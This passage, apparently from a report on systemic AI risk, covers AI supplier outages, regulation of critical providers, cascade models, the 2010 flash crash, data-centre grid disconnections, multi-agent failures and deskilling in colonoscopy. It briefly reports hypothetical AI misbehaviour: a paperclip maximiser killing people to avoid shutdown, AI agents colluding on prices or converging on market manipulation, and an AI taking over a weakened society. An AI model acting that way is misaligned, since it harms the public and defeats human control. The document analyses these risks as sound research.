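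An earlier dispute is a closer test of what happens when customers lose AI models they already use. Kahn recalls that in February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. But agencies that obeyed presumably had time to plan the change, and the order applied only to federal agencies.

A second American supplier might not have protected a customer either. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. If one government can stop both models, a hospital in Lyon that uses them still has a single point of failure, even if they run on separate clouds.

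### Outages of established services

Outages show what happens when people lose a service they already rely on, though only for hours at a time. On August 24, 2026, errors affected several Claude models, including Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Opus 5, and had already lasted more than two hours when Sharma (2026) reported on them in *You're not alone*. The first model Anthropic listed as affected was Opus 4.8, which had been the obvious fallback in June. An older model from the same supplier is a good fallback when a government bans the newest one, but it may be useless when the supplier's systems fail.

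Another outage followed on September 29. Schoon (2026) reported in *It's not just you, Claude is down in confirmed partial outage* that Anthropic had confirmed it affected several services. Some users couldn't log in, and Schenck (2026) reported in *Is Claude down for you?* that the company advised anyone already signed in not to sign out. People can easily overlook the login system when they list what an AI service depends on, but customers who can't log in can't use the model even when it is working perfectly.

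In the year before the August outage, Outage.Report's *Is Claude down?* recorded 17 incidents, averaging 49 minutes and totaling 13 hours 59 minutes. If every incident had been a complete failure, Claude would have been available about 99.84 percent of the time. The site relies heavily on user complaints, so it may count partial failures as outages and miss outages that few people noticed.

Most organisations can manage without an AI service for 14 hours a year, especially if each outage lasts less than an hour. None of these outages came close to causing severe disruption. The evidence consists of a long loss of models that were almost new and short losses of models in established use. Nobody has yet seen a widely used base model disappear for weeks after thousands of organisations had arranged their work around it, which is the case that matters most for large-scale harm.

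Such a loss would probably be much worse than the June case, because a model tends to become harder to replace the longer a company uses it. A company can go back to its old method in the first week, but after two years it may have cancelled the old software, written thousands of instructions tailored to that model, and lost the staff who could do the work without it.

### How finance regulates its suppliers

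Financial regulators have done more than most regulators to treat suppliers as a risk to a whole system. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets European regulators supervise technology companies that banks and insurers depend on. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the regulators chose the first companies to supervise. They collected the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. They then judged how important each supplier was to the system, whether it supported critical functions, and how easily firms could replace it. Suppliers could object before the final decision.

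In November 2025 the regulators named 19 companies as critical technology providers to the financial sector. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) divides them into large cloud companies, data centre operators, network providers and makers of financial technology. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* also lists Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP.

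Britain has a similar system, the critical third parties regime. The Treasury decides which suppliers to include, usually on the regulators' recommendation. In July 2026 it started with the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On November 17 it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

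The cloud companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Tech Monitor. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says the regulators can demand information and enforce special rules. But they oversee only the services that matter to the financial system, and each bank remains responsible for its own contingency plans. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* also says that being on the list is not official authorisation.

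Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the British list or the first EU list. Google and Microsoft are on both, and they also develop or sell AI models, but being listed doesn't necessarily bring the models under supervision. If a bank uses a model through a designated cloud provider, regulators may be able to examine the provider but have no authority over the company that trained the model.

Starting with cloud providers was reasonable because they appear to be more concentrated than model developers and harder to replace. A bank can often switch models after some testing, while moving all its records to another cloud can take years. The argument for adding model developers will get stronger as banks build more of their work around particular models. In the 2026 survey, 40 percent of respondents rated dependence on critical outside suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63 percent expected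 to do so within one to three years.

In an April 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee, the Bank of England wrote that a group of regulators and companies was studying the risks of concentration among model providers. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned in November that AI was making the financial system more interconnected through common technologies and providers.

However, designation would not have kept Fable 5 running in June. British regulators could require an American developer to plan for a sudden withdrawal and to warn its customers quickly, but they can't overrule a US export order. Only the banks' own fallbacks would have helped with the shutdown.

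### What a spare supplier costs

Keeping a second AI supplier as a backup is expensive even if a company never uses it. The company has to negotiate another contract, check another supplier's security, and adapt its software to a model that responds differently to the same instructions. It also has to retest the software whenever either model changes. The second supplier may also hold copies of sensitive data, which gives attackers another place to steal it from.

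Suppose a spare AI service costs a company £200,000 a year, and its main service is down for 14 hours a year. If the spare covers all those hours, it pays for itself only when an hour without AI costs the company more than about £14,300. Many offices lose far less because staff can do something else for an hour, though a large payments company may lose far more.

Rare, long losses can change this calculation. If there is also a 2 percent chance each year of a withdrawal that lasts 19 days, the expected loss rises by 0.02 × 19 × 24, or about 9 hours a year. The spare is then worthwhile if an outage costs at least about £8,700 an hour. The 2 percent is a guess, but the example shows that a company that plans only for ordinary outages may leave out a large part of the risk. Long withdrawals are a better reason for a spare than the 49-minute failures, which often end before anyone has finished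 switching. If switching takes half an hour, the spare saves only 19 minutes of an average outage.

Payments companies can't wait half an hour, so some pay for a stronger arrangement. Form3's chief legal officer, quoted by Wraight, says the company runs its services on several clouds at once to keep payments moving. This avoids the delay because the second cloud is already doing part of the work. Daily use also confirms that the second cloud works, whereas a spare left unused for a year may have an expired password.

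Most organisations need a backup AI system for only a few tasks. A hospital that uses AI to check doses and write newsletters could go three weeks without the newsletters. For dose checks, it might keep a smaller open model on its own computers, where no supplier or government could easily switch it off. The smaller model would probably make more mistakes and might share some of the main model's errors, but it only has to be better than no check at all.

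Backup suppliers protect a whole industry less well than they protect a single customer. Suppose the largest supplier handles 60 percent of all AI requests, and the next largest handles 30 percent and could handle a quarter more than it does now. If the largest fails, the second can take on another 7.5 percent of all requests, which is one eighth of what the failed supplier was handling. A hundred banks may each reasonably contract with the second supplier for backup, but if they all need it at once, it may be able to serve only a few of them.

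## How a local failure spreads through connected systems

If the customers of a failed AI supplier all switch to the next largest one, they may overload it, and its own customers will then need a third supplier. How far such a cascade spreads depends on how the parts are connected and how quickly somebody can separate them.

### Normal accidents and their critics

In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Another instrument led them to believe the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

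The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the accident, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents like this however careful their operators are. Such systems have *complex interaction*, which means that parts affect one another in ways operators don't expect and can't easily see. They also have *tight coupling*, which means that there is little time or slack to stop a failure from spreading between parts. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff have time to fix a timetabling error before it causes other problems. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so its operators know what to look out for. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow thought this placed two demands on its managers that they couldn't both meet. They need people on the spot who can improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but they also need strict central rules because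 failures spread too quickly for discussion.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at Berkeley disagreed with Perrow. They studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. A carrier's strict hierarchy handled routine work, but in busy periods authority passed to whoever knew most, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. The carriers therefore combined central rules with local judgement, which Perrow had thought impossible. Crews also trained constantly and kept spare people and equipment.

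The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents with US nuclear weapons. No nuclear war has started by accident, which supports the optimists, but Sagan found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring, the alarm that sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin was the signal for pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. A car with flashing lights stopped them on the runway. Sagan ended up closer to Perrow's view, partly because safety devices had themselves caused some of the danger.

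Evidence can't easily settle the dispute, because Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, and a plant with thirty safe years may be well run or lucky. Good management very probably makes accidents rarer. But the carrier crews had years of practice with equipment that changed slowly, which a company that replaces its AI model every few months doesn't get. AI agents may also make interactions harder to see, because they can leave operators to deal with connections that nobody designed. Reed and colleagues point out that an agent can recruit other agents and outside tools to reach its goal, and that some of them may be untrustworthy.

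### A simple model of cascades

Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to R failures in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the initial failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

An R of 0.5 gives 2 failures in total, and an R of 0.9 gives 10. Small changes matter most when R is close to 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about a fifth of a failure, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. At R of 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and a cascade can grow until, for example, an operator intervenes or nothing is left to fail.

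Cascades with the same R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, can vary widely in size. Suppose the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for independent events. With an R of 0.9, about 41 percent of initial failures then cause no others, while nearly 2 percent lead to a total of more than 100. Even with an R of 1.5, about 42 percent of cascades die out by themselves. A long record of failures that stayed small is therefore weak evidence that R is low.

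AI could raise or lower R. Suppose a failed system is connected to five others. The failure takes 50 minutes on average to reach each of them, and engineers take 10 minutes on average to isolate the failed system. If both events have a constant chance of happening in any given minute, the chance that the failure reaches a particular neighbour before engineers isolate the failed system is 10 / (10 + 50), or one in six. R is then 5/6, and the expected total is 6 failed systems, including the first.

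- Faster reactions: AI makes the connected systems react ten times faster, so the failure spreads in 5 minutes. If the engineers still need 10 minutes, the chance rises to 10/15 and R to 3.3.
- New connections: a sixth neighbour raises R to exactly 1.
- Faster repair: AI monitoring halves the engineers' time to 5 minutes and changes nothing else. R drops to about 0.45 and the expected total to 1.8.

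If AI makes both the spread and the repair of failures ten times faster, R stays at 5/6. So speed is dangerous mainly when failures spread faster but the response doesn't speed up, which is likely wherever a person still has to approve it.

The model's main weakness is that it keeps R fixed. When a power line fails, its current moves to neighbouring lines and brings them closer to failing, so R can rise as the cascade grows.

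### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

US share prices had been falling all day on May 6, 2010, when they dropped another 5 or 6 percent within minutes and then recovered most of that loss almost as quickly. The staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in their final findings that September.

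At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in prices. Its program aimed to make up 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. These traders keep their holdings small, so they soon began to sell, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

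This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though there were hardly any real buyers. An earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes. At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

The crash had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many trading firms' systems paused automatically in response to the unusual price movements, which removed most of the remaining buyers. ForexLive (2010) reported that the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities were also at least 5 to 20 seconds late. Some orders met only placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and shares in large companies sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent above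 or below those just before the crash.

These programs were far simpler than today's AI, and the main ones did what their owners wanted. How much each contributed is still disputed. The futures exchange objected that the fund's sales were a small part of the market. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing orders he meant to cancel, and US prosecutors said this had contributed to the crash, so misuse probably played some part. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues studied the trading records and concluded in 2017 that high-frequency traders had made the fall worse but had not started it.

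Regulators responded by adding more automatic trading halts. Within weeks the SEC approved a five-minute pause for any large company's shares that moved 10 percent in five minutes. Starting in 2013, price bands replaced this rule. Most large companies' shares can't trade more than 5 percent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes, and if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The whole market now pauses for 15 minutes after a fall of 7 percent, and again at 13 percent, and closes for the day at 20 percent. The market hit the 7 percent limit four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed each time.

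But halts can also spread a disturbance. On August 24, 2015, US exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times, often in funds that hold many stocks, and traders struggled to value the funds while some of those stocks weren't trading either. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock market after a 7 percent fall. As prices approached that level, investors apparently hurried to sell before they were locked in. The market closed early twice in four days, and the regulator dropped the rule. A halt seems to work best when it is short and people expect trading to resume soon.

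### AI and herding in financial markets

*Herding* occurs when many investors make the same trade because they copy one another or react alike to the same information. In April 2025, a Bank of England report on AI in the financial system warned that firms using similar models and data could take similar positions and so amplify a shock. It also warned that a trading model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make one more likely, without anyone intending it. In February 2025, Michael Barr, then the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had warned that AI agents told to maximise profits might converge on strategies that amount to coordinated manipulation.

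In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities in the largest economies, listed correlated trading among AI's dangers. Its October 2025 report on monitoring found that most authorities were at an early stage and lacked good data on how firms used AI. The Board's warning about correlated trading and the Bank of England's November 2026 warning about common providers both describe what could happen, and the 2025 reports did not identify any crash caused by correlated AI trading.

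Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve, however, found in a 2025 simulation that language models followed the crowd less than human professionals had in the same trading game, though the models did herd when told to maximise profit. This is reassuring about copying, but less reassuring about monoculture, where many traders rely on the same model. Each trader in the game had private information, whereas a thousand copies of one model reading the same news could all sell without copying anyone.

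Reed and colleagues argue that when AI acts autonomously, supervision after the event becomes an ineffective way to manage risk. The flash crash supports their argument, since investigators took nearly five months to explain events that lasted about half an hour. Supervisors can still learn from such events and change the rules, but during a crash only automatic barriers are fast enough to help.

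### Data centres that leave the grid together

A power grid has even less slack than a market, because supply has to match demand at every moment and nobody can pause the grid. Operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a power station. Data centres have created the opposite problem, a sudden loss of demand, which makes frequency and voltage rise. If they rise too far, other equipment may disconnect to protect itself. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* quotes a comparison of this loss of demand to a large nuclear plant starting up immediately and without warning.

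This happened in Northern Virginia on July 10, 2024, according to *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid. At about 7 p.m. a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. The line's controls cut the current and then tried to restore it, because many short circuits are temporary. This one was permanent, so the attempts from both ends of the line produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second but cut the voltage nearby to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

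Data centres switch to backup power, often batteries, when the voltage dips, and many switch back as soon as it recovers. Some also count the dips and, typically after three in a minute, stay on backup power until somebody reconnects them by hand. In this incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand immediately left the grid and did not return for hours.

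The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted roughly 60 separate data-centre loads, which each dropped between 2 and 85 megawatts. The grid withstood the loss, and its frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, against a normal 60. But its operators had not expected the loss and had to lower the voltage.

Trying to re-energize a power line after a fault is sensible, and so is disconnecting from a grid whose voltage keeps dipping. The combination caused the trouble, much as Perrow's theory would suggest. But the failure was mostly correlated rather than cascading, because the data centres were reacting to the same dips and not to one another.

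A larger event on July 22, 2026, may have included a real cascade. Part of another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia came loose, apparently because of badly tightened bolts. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, reported that 2,970 megawatts of data-centre demand disconnected, which raised the voltage, and that the high voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. By that account, each megawatt lost in the first round led to the loss of about 0.37 more, which is the value of R for that round. PJM put the total loss at about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4 percent of its demand and the largest it had experienced.

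The records in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) make the figure of 0.37 doubtful. The local utility Dominion's controls had retried the faulty line 15 and 10 seconds before the later loss, so new dips may have caused some of that loss. PJM's measurements show that demand had fallen by nearly 3,800 megawatts almost a minute before the time Dominion gives for it. Both organisations' findings are preliminary, and until they are reconciled, 0.37 is better treated as an upper estimate.

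There was no blackout. PJM brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes, against the 30 its standards allow, and the data centres returned within half an hour. A similar loss might be harder to manage in Texas, where the grid is smaller and has only weak links to its neighbours. *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (Webb, 2026) quotes Ricardo de Azevedo, an executive at a company that sells backup power to data centres, who thinks a simultaneous loss of 2,600 megawatts in West Texas could take down the whole region. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the state's grid operator also warns of instability as these losses grow.

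### How much of this is due to AI

NERC's review describes the demand lost in 2024 as "exclusively data center-type load" and gives no figure for AI's share. Data centres also run websites, store files and mine cryptocurrency, and the counters that disconnected them protect any kind of computer. If AI accounted for a third of the 2026 loss, the remaining loss of about 2,500 megawatts would still have been well above that in any earlier event in PJM's region. So far, AI has probably made such events bigger, and its contribution is growing. PJM (2026) reports serving about 10,000 megawatts of large computing loads and forecasts that up to 30,000 more will arrive by 2030.

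The AI models' answers did not affect any of this. A model could pass every safety test and still run in a building that disconnects from the grid at the third voltage dip. Finding this danger requires examining the settings of the building's power supply, and the authorities have started to ask for such checks.

### What grid authorities now require

NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert issued in May, set out seven "essential actions" for grid companies. They include collecting data on how each data centre's protection works, testing new sites before they open, and installing recorders that capture what a site does during a fault. The actions are voluntary, but companies had to report on their progress. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the urgency to changes in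 demand that happen within seconds and leave "little or no room for real-time responses".

A *ride-through* requirement, which obliges a data centre to stay connected during brief disturbances, would do most to prevent a repeat. Texas adopted one on July 9, 2026. It covers computing sites that got permission to connect on or after November 15, 2025, and those that trip off anyway could face disconnection. A week later, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, ordered it to submit binding national standards by the end of the year (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). The Virginia event happened six days after FERC's order.

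NERC and PJM both submitted proposals in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). PJM expected NERC's first standards to leave out ride-through requirements, which should follow in 2027. PJM's proposal includes them and would apply from January 16, 2027, if FERC approves it. Existing sites would have at least another year to comply, so a repeat of the July event remains possible until at least 2028.

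Size limits could leave another gap, because a hundred small sites with the same counter could do as much damage as a few very large ones. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) describes a NERC draft that applies to computing loads of 50 megawatts or more, and PJM uses the same threshold. In 2024 the average loss at each of the 60 or so points was only about 25 megawatts. Some of those points may have belonged to larger sites that the rules would cover, so it isn't clear how much demand would be exempt.

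The industry's main objection is cost. Jessi Goostree of the Texas Blockchain Council, which represents cryptocurrency miners, told Webb that compliance would cost members between $500,000 and $1 million per megawatt, and thought the state should have considered whether new power lines and generators could solve the problem instead. For a 1,000-megawatt site, that is up to $1 billion. An AI data centre of that size costs tens of billions to build and equip, so compliance would add a small share to the total, but the share would be much larger for a miner with cheaper machines. Data centres and other large industrial users also dispute the regulators' authority over what happens on the customer's side of the meter.

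Data-centre owners have little reason to stop their sites disconnecting early on their own, because disconnecting protects their expensive computers while everyone else on the grid bears the risk. The risk is therefore structural, which is a good case for a rule that binds all large sites at once. Grid operators dealt with a similar problem when wind and solar equipment was set to disconnect during minor disturbances, and PJM agreed voluntary ride-through guidelines for that equipment in 2019.

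### Sound agents, bad results

Markets and grids show how simple automatic rules can interact badly. AI agents can bargain, make plans and respond to one another's plans, so they can interact in many more ways. Lewis Hammond and colleagues set out a taxonomy of the dangers in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. It has three main categories, which depend on what the agents want and whether anybody wants them to cooperate:

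- *Miscoordination.* The agents have compatible goals but still fail to achieve them together. In the invented blackout, no home controller had any reason to want the grid to fail, but a million of them chose the same minute.
- *Conflict.* The agents have different goals, and pursuing them leaves everyone worse off. If every hospital had an agent that bought extra diesel at the first sign of a shortage, the hospitals could create the shortage they feared.
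- *Collusion.* The agents cooperate when people don't want them to, for example by keeping prices high when they should compete.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make these failures more likely. Two resemble the cascades above most closely: *network effects*, in which connections between agents spread an error or a change in behaviour, and *destabilising dynamics*, in which agents react to one another in self-reinforcing loops. The others are unequal information, selection pressures that reward undesirable behaviour, difficulty making trustworthy promises, abilities or goals that a group of agents has but no individual member does, and new opportunities for attackers. The list is a useful checklist, but it doesn't show how common each problem is, and much of its evidence comes from experiments and simpler software.

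Petrol stations in Germany offer some evidence from a real market. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied their profit margins after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. The researchers had to infer which stations used it from sudden changes in how the stations set prices, so the result is only suggestive.

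Two pricing programs on Amazon provide a clear example of destabilising dynamics. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two sellers offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook, for more than a million dollars each. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other program set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's, perhaps because that seller didn't have the book and would have to buy a copy to fill an order. Each rule is reasonable against a competitor whose price is fixed, but together they multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.27, or about 1.27, every time both programs had updated. At that rate, a $100 book passes $20 million after about 52 rounds. The real price peaked at more than $23 million.

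Nobody paid the inflated price, so the only harm was embarrassment. But neither seller could have found the problem by studying only its own program, because the price grows only if the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the increase.

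## Lost skills, failed recovery and the step from disruption to catastrophe

All the outages and crashes described so far ended in recovery, most within days. Germany and Japan rebuilt their economies within a couple of decades of losing the Second World War. Most compound scenarios, including the invented blackout, stop at the disaster and leave out what people do next. A disaster becomes a catastrophe only if recovery also fails, and that failure needs an explanation.

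### The accumulative hypothesis

One possible explanation is what Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the *accumulative hypothesis*. On this hypothesis, many smaller AI-related harms could weaken a society's *resilience*, its ability to absorb a shock and recover, until a further shock causes irreversible collapse. Climate change works in a similar way, since many small emissions add up to a large effect.

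Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the usual "decisive" picture, in which one extremely capable AI system suddenly takes over. In the best-known example, a system told to make as many paper clips as possible kills everyone, because people might switch it off and their bodies contain material it can use.

Kasirzadeh compares the two pictures using systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. In this analysis, a disaster begins with a small disturbance that spreads to connected parts. The effects then amplify one another until the system passes a threshold and changes abruptly. In the decisive picture, the disturbance comes from a single AI that can reach almost every part of society, and each success makes it harder to stop. In the accumulative picture, many ordinary AI systems each disturb a few parts of the economy, politics or the military. These harms make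 one another worse, and society gradually loses its ability to correct them.

Kasirzadeh's main illustration is a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER", which takes place in 2040. The letters stand for five groups of harms that have built up by then:

- *Manipulation.* Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
- *Insecurity.* Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
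- *Surveillance and erosion of trust.* Democracies have adopted the monitoring methods of authoritarian states.
- *Economic destabilisation.* Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.
- *Rights infringement.* Constant profiling leads people to censor themselves.

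Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and the crash leads to riots. After years of disinformation, people distrust one another and the authorities, which makes it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communications make more mistakes in the chaos. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

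The trigger in this story is a crime, as are several of the earlier harms, so the story does involve misuse of AI. The argument doesn't depend on that, because a solar storm could black out the same grids and the society of 2040 would be just as badly placed to respond. The ending is a bigger weakness, because Kasirzadeh explains at length why this society is fragile but says much less about why the survivors couldn't rebuild over the following century.

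*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) makes a related argument that depends less on a particular story. It claims that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will interact to do much more damage than they would separately, and that the total damage will be enough for an existential catastrophe. Bales rules out the decisive picture by assuming that no single actor dominates the world, that people can keep up with the pace of change, and that no AI pursues an unlimited goal at all costs. Bales aims only to show that the danger is plausible enough to study, as NASA studies the ways a mission might fail.

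The most useful part of Bales's paper explains how unrelated harms could interact by using up society's general ability to deal with problems. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments. Responding to frequent attacks and accidents could exhaust money, staff and public patience. Rich people, who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities, would have less reason to fix what has gone wrong. If disinformation spreads, people may not agree on what the problem is.

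Bales thinks a society in this state could, without collapsing physically, come under the control of a few extremely powerful people, companies or states, or hand most important decisions to AI. Such a society would also be easier for an AI to take over, so an attempt that would fail today might succeed.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggested that a serious accident might persuade people to ban dangerous AI. Drawing on Kasirzadeh's distinction, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh finds this plausible for decisive risks but less so for accumulative ones, because the failures that come before a collapse may look harmless. Banks, for example, ran down their cash reserves for decades before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures didn't lead to stricter rules.

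Vredenburgh also doubts that the precautionary principle would help. Roughly, under this principle governments should avoid policies that have a significant chance of causing very serious harm. No single decision to use AI in a bank or a ministry has such a chance, so the principle permits each one, even if it would forbid all of them together.

### Four premises

The accumulative argument rests on four premises:

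1. AI-related harms accumulate faster than people repair them.
2. These harms weaken defences that protect society against many kinds of shock.
3. There is a threshold of weakness beyond which a moderate shock causes collapse.
4. Such a shock arrives while society is past the threshold.

A steady supply of new harms isn't enough to make the first premise true. Suppose AI does 10 units of damage to a society's institutions every year, and people repair half of the existing damage every year. The total levels off at 20 units, because people then repair the same 10 units a year that AI adds. If AI did twice as much damage, the total would level off at 40. But if AI still did 10 units a year and people repaired only a fifth of the existing damage, the total would level off at 50. A fall in the rate of repair can therefore be more dangerous than a large rise in harm.

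Nobody has measured how fast harm grows or how fast repair happens across a whole society. In some areas, harm is clearly growing faster than repair. Virginia's data centres, for example, caused a much larger sudden loss of demand in 2026 than in 2024, and rules to prevent a repeat are not yet in place. In other areas, AI speeds up repair, as when it helped researchers show that the PHP flaws were urgent.

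Bales's best evidence for the claim about shared defences is the Covid-19 pandemic. In Britain it consumed so much governmental, medical and scientific effort that at its peaks the health system had little capacity left for anything else. AI harms could have a similar effect if they were large and frequent, but no AI harm so far has come close. AI could also strengthen these defences. Bales acknowledges that it might make governments more capable, and that a dramatic accident might lead to rules that prevent other harms, but sets these possibilities aside to explore the worst cases. That's reasonable in a study of what could go wrong, but it means we can't use the paper to judge how likely a catastrophe is.

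The claim that disruption turns into catastrophe at a threshold has the least support. Cascades in banks and power grids have thresholds, but a whole society might instead get steadily worse, which would give people plenty of warning. Kasirzadeh leaves the location of any threshold to future research and recommends computer simulations to study how the harms interact.

The last premise is the easiest to accept, because pandemics, wars and severe storms keep happening. If a large enough shock has a 2 percent chance of occurring each year, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent. But if society got back below the threshold after five years, the chance of a shock in that time would be about 10 percent.

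### Does AI erode the skills people would fall back on?

The premise about shared defences is easiest to test for human skill. A nurse who can work out a dose by hand helps protect patients from software errors, cyberattacks and power cuts. *Deskilling* is the loss of such abilities through reliance on a tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) counts people as deskilled if, without the tool, they now make worse decisions than they would have made had they never used it. Nobody can observe the same doctor both with and without a history of using AI, so researchers have to rely on imperfect comparisons.

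The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, the centres used the software only on some days. On the other days, over about three months, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely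 explanation.

A heavier workload is a more plausible explanation for the fall in detection. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The study has no record of how long they spent looking, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important omission. The patients also differed between the two periods. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences.

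The results from days with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients on those days, a smaller share than before the software arrived. The difference could be chance, but we would also expect it if a heavier workload or a change in patients had lowered detection on all days. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because the doctors working without it had already lost some skill.

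*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with two other measures, which did not fall significantly. One of them, the average number of adenomas per patient, only weakly supports this objection, because it fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, which is the same proportion as the main result. The other, the number of advanced adenomas (the most dangerous kind), barely changed, but these are so rare that the study could have missed a large change.

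A later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. These are the shares of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
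|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear with time. In that case, doctors would perform worst at the start of an outage and then improve. The Norwegian trial also can't rule out a lasting loss, because its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

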